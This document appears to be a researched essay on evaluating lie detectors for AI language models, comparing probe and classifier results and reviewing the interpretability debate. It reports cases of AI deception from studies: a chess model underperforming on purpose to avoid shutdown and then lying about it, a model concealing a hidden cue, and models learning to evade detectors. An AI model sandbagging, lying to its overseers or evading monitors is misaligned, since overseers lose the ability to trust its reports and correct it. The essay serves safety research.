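| Detector | Lies on instruction | Lies after training |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| A probe that reads activations as the model answers "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| A classifier that uses the model's answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

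Apollo's probe still detected a signal, scoring 0.75 on the accuracy index, which doesn't depend on a dividing line. The researchers had set the dividing line using ordinary conversations, and it was evidently in the wrong place for these models. Engineers would have the same trouble with a new model, because they would need examples of its lies to know where to put the line.

The remaining detector, a language model that read the chain of thought as well as the answer, scored 0.82 on the trained lies. But the researchers had kept only examples in which the chain of thought revealed the hidden belief, which favoured this detector. The detector would also have less evidence if a model wrote little reasoning, as GPT-6 Astra often does.

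In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a project in Anthropic's fellowship programme, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) retrained models to answer whether they had just lied, using about 200,000 examples from 12 settings. In one setting, a model playing chess learned that its owners would shut it down if its rating rose above 1,200. It then chose a worse move than it could have found, and stood by it when the user asked whether it was its best. In another, earlier examples taught a model that a star marked the right answer. The model then chose a wrong answer marked with a star and justified the choice without mentioning the star.

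Retraining the detectors raised their accuracy index from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training data, but it was only 0.70–0.75 on new kinds. Training on one false claim of inability helped detect another, but training on factual lies did not help with role-play. The detectors seem to have learned what each setting looked like rather than what the lies had in common.

The highest score among the 2026 results, 0.98–0.99, came from a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, which the researchers asked about the lies without retraining it. This involved no mind reading, since the model judged the text of a conversation. Some settings also included instructions to lie, which made the task easy for a judge that could see those instructions. The score is therefore a poor guide to detecting lies that leave no trace in the text.

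FAR.AI's *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* argues that monitoring text has structural limits and that methods using a model's internal representations are more promising. That may prove right for models that keep their reasoning out of the text, but so far reading text has worked better. Cooney and colleagues worked hard to improve probes that read a single layer, but the best such probe reached a balanced accuracy of only 0.91 on GLM 5.1, even on lies the model was instructed to tell. They suggest reading several layers at once or training detectors on many different models that lie.

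### Finding a confirmed lie

All these scores depend on knowing which answers were lies, and Smith and colleagues argue that researchers often don't know. They are most concerned with strategic deception, in which a system tries to make someone believe something false to achieve a goal, but a model can say false things for many other reasons.

| Why the statement is false | Example | Is it strategic deception? |
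|---|---|---|
| Error | The model gives a wrong answer about an event that happened after its training data ended | No |
| Reflex | Training has taught it to answer wrongly whenever the user's name is Alice | Probably not |
| Role-play | It plays a secret agent who assures the president that missing documents are safe | Unclear |
| Instruction | A researcher tells it to give a false answer | Probably not |
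| Changed belief | A prompt tells Google's Gemini that it is a different model, Qwen, and it seems to accept this | Probably not |
| Strategy | It fails a test on purpose because it expects a low score to get it released | Yes |

When Smith and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro play the secret agent, it described its rigid posture and steady voice as if writing a novel. When they asked it who would be most likely to write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. The model may have been playing a role, with no intention of deceiving anyone. Apollo's insider-trading test has the same weakness, because it casts the model as a trading program called Alpha that lies to its boss.

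When asked to stop role-playing, Gemini almost always dropped characters like the secret agent and described itself as Gemini, but it was very hard to make it stop claiming to be Qwen. Smith and colleagues think the Qwen prompt may have changed what Gemini believed about itself. If so, a good detector should classify the claim as honest, and a researcher who had labelled it a lie would wrongly count that as the detector's error.

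Bad labels are common. When Hopkins and colleagues had GPT-5 review their examples with full information, about 25% of the labels changed. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive, and for most of them found little evidence that the models believed what they were supposedly hiding. A detector's low score on these models may therefore mean either that the detector failed or that there was no lie to detect.

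Smith and colleagues considered several ways around the problem. Researchers could count only lies that a model admits in its chain of thought. These labels would be fairly reliable, but they would leave out the lies a model doesn't admit, which matter most for a detector that reads activations. Researchers could also train a belief into a model and then have it lie about that belief, but they would still have to check that the model had adopted it. Studying agents in real use might be better, since an agent's actions can contradict its words, though an agent's actions usually have many possible explanations. Finally, researchers could hope that detectors that work on simple lies will also work on strategic ones. They may well do so, but researchers can't test this without confirmed strategic lies.

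Lie detectors for models are also hard to test, because to show that a model is lying, researchers have to show that it believes something else, which is itself a kind of lie detection. They can therefore test a new detector only on lies that some other method has already caught, which may be the easier ones to detect.

A capable model might make lie detectors even harder to test. Cooney and colleagues point out that it could recognise the test and lie clumsily, saving subtler lies for later. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) reports that training a model against a detector can also teach it to evade the detector instead of being honest.

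These difficulties call for caution, but not everyone finds them discouraging. One researcher, replying on LessWrong to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, agreed that progress had been slow for the reasons it gives but remained optimistic about the work. Cooney and colleagues propose contests in which one team builds models that lie and another tries to catch them without raising too many false alarms. The lies in these contests might not resemble those of a future model, but the contests could quickly expose a weak detector.

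### An honest model can still be wrong

Like the laboratory head, a model can be honest and wrong, and even a perfect lie detector would not reveal its honest mistakes. If a superhuman model's safety assessment had 100 steps, and the model had an independent 99% chance of getting each one right, the chance of getting them all right would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

Hopkins and colleagues note that a lie detector scores only assertions, so a model, like a person, can still conceal a great deal by leaving things out. A model may also pursue a harmful goal without being aware of it. Cooney and colleagues think it is probably possible to train a model that could not report its own bad goals even if it were honest, so they want engineers to look for such goals directly.

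A perfect detector would still be very valuable, because engineers could choose the questions. If they worried about omissions, they could ask "Did you leave out any result that would make us delay the release?" A model that had left one out would have to disclose it, refuse to answer or tell a lie that the detector would catch. In the vault example, people could ask "Does the video show what is really happening?" If the honest answer was no, they could reject a complicated plan without understanding how the theft would have worked.

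The engineers would then have a model that was honest but could still be wrong. They could reasonably check much less of its work and concentrate on the points where it reported doubt. For an irreversible decision, they would want a second opinion from another model unlikely to make the same mistakes.

### Amodei's case and Nanda's reply

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei argues that people need to see inside AI models because a deceptive model's behaviour is unreliable evidence. He compares asking a model whether it is deceptive to asking someone whether he is a terrorist. The answer might reveal something, but it is obviously unreliable. He wants an "MRI for AI", a scan that would probably detect a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie and seek power.

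Amodei bet strongly that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems within five to ten years, and gave Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. His hope rested partly on an experiment in which one team secretly gave a model a flaw and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. Anthropic had also identified more than 30 million concepts inside Claude 3 Sonnet. But he thought even a small model might contain a billion or more, in which case the researchers had found about 3% at most.

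Neel Nanda once agreed that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025), he accepts that behaviour is weak evidence but objects that people hold internal evidence to a lower standard. Interpretability tools make errors and miss things. An engineer who finds a mechanism for deceiving users has learned something important, but failing to find one does not show that deception is absent, because the engineer may have looked in the wrong place.

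Nanda doubts that any current line of research, whether or not it looks inside the model, will produce highly reliable safeguards for superintelligence. He suggests a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe as a rough standard for "highly reliable". He has since become more pessimistic about the most ambitious form of interpretability research. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, reports that Nanda now considers it "probably dead".

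One of the readers who defended interpretability in the comments on Nanda's essay pointed out that companies take far more care to make a model's answers sound friendly than researchers do with the models they study. The model's internal states may therefore be a more faithful guide than its answers, and the advantage may be larger in real products than in experiments. This is a good argument against relying on conversation alone, but it doesn't show that the internal evidence is good enough.

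Another reader suggested that engineers who understood 99.9% of a model could run only the part they understood, so they wouldn't have to prove that no deception was hidden in the model. A critic answered that no explanation so far accounts for more than about 20–50% of the small parts of a model that it tries to explain. Even 99.9% might be too little, because if a model contains a billion concepts, the remaining 0.1% is a million concepts. Nanda fears that a superintelligence could hide something in a system that people think they understand.

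Amodei can also reply that interpretability is useful before it is complete, since each advance helps diagnose some problems. Nanda agrees, and recommends continued investment in it. They disagree mainly about how reliable it can become and how soon. The results on trained lies favour Nanda so far and make the 2027 goal look ambitious, but don't settle Amodei's longer forecast of 2030 to 2035.

### What "verified" can mean

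People who want to verify that a model is honest may be asking for very different amounts of evidence.

A test verifies honesty in the weakest sense if passing it is evidence of honesty. Lie detectors for models can already do this. Suppose engineers think there is a 50% chance that an answer is honest, and they use a detector that catches 65% of lies and clears 65% of honest answers. If the answer passes, the probability that it is honest rises to 65%. Evidence this weak might justify looking at a suspicious answer before an ordinary one, but it would be a poor reason to release a model.

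A stronger kind of verification combines the detector with other safeguards. Suppose it misses 35% of lies, a monitor that reads the chain of thought misses 20%, and tests of the model's behaviour miss 40%. If the misses are independent, only 0.35 × 0.2 × 0.4, or about 3%, of lies escape all of them. But some lies may be hard for every method to catch. If 10% of lies escape all the safeguards together, and the misses are independent for the rest, the total is

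0.1 + 0.9 × 0.028 = 0.125

or about one lie in eight. Adding another safeguard helps most when it fails on different lies from the others. That is Nanda's reason for including interpretability, and it applies even if a probe is less accurate than a monitor that reads text.

Probes also need little computation. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* describes one that recognised high-stakes conversations about as well as a language model trained for the task, with up to a million times less computation. A company could run such a probe on a million messages and send the 1% that looked most worrying to a slower monitor that uses more computation. Cooney and colleagues call the hope that lie detectors can contribute to a wider set of tools in this way the "weak hope" for lie detection, and consider it plausible. A detector could contribute even if it reacted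 to misbehaviour in general rather than to lies specifically.

Their "strong hope" is for claims such as "this model does not believe it has this goal, with at least 95% probability". They think current methods fall well short of this. People who wanted to trust a superhuman model without checking its work would need a claim at least this strong, and many would want proof.

Tests alone can't prove that a detector will catch every lie, but they can put an upper bound on how often it misses one. If a detector catches all of n independent lies, engineers can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 3/n of lies of that kind. To show that it misses fewer than one in a thousand, it would have to catch all of about 3,000 confirmed lies. Those lies would also have to resemble those of a highly capable model strategically hiding its goals, and researchers don't yet have examples of these.
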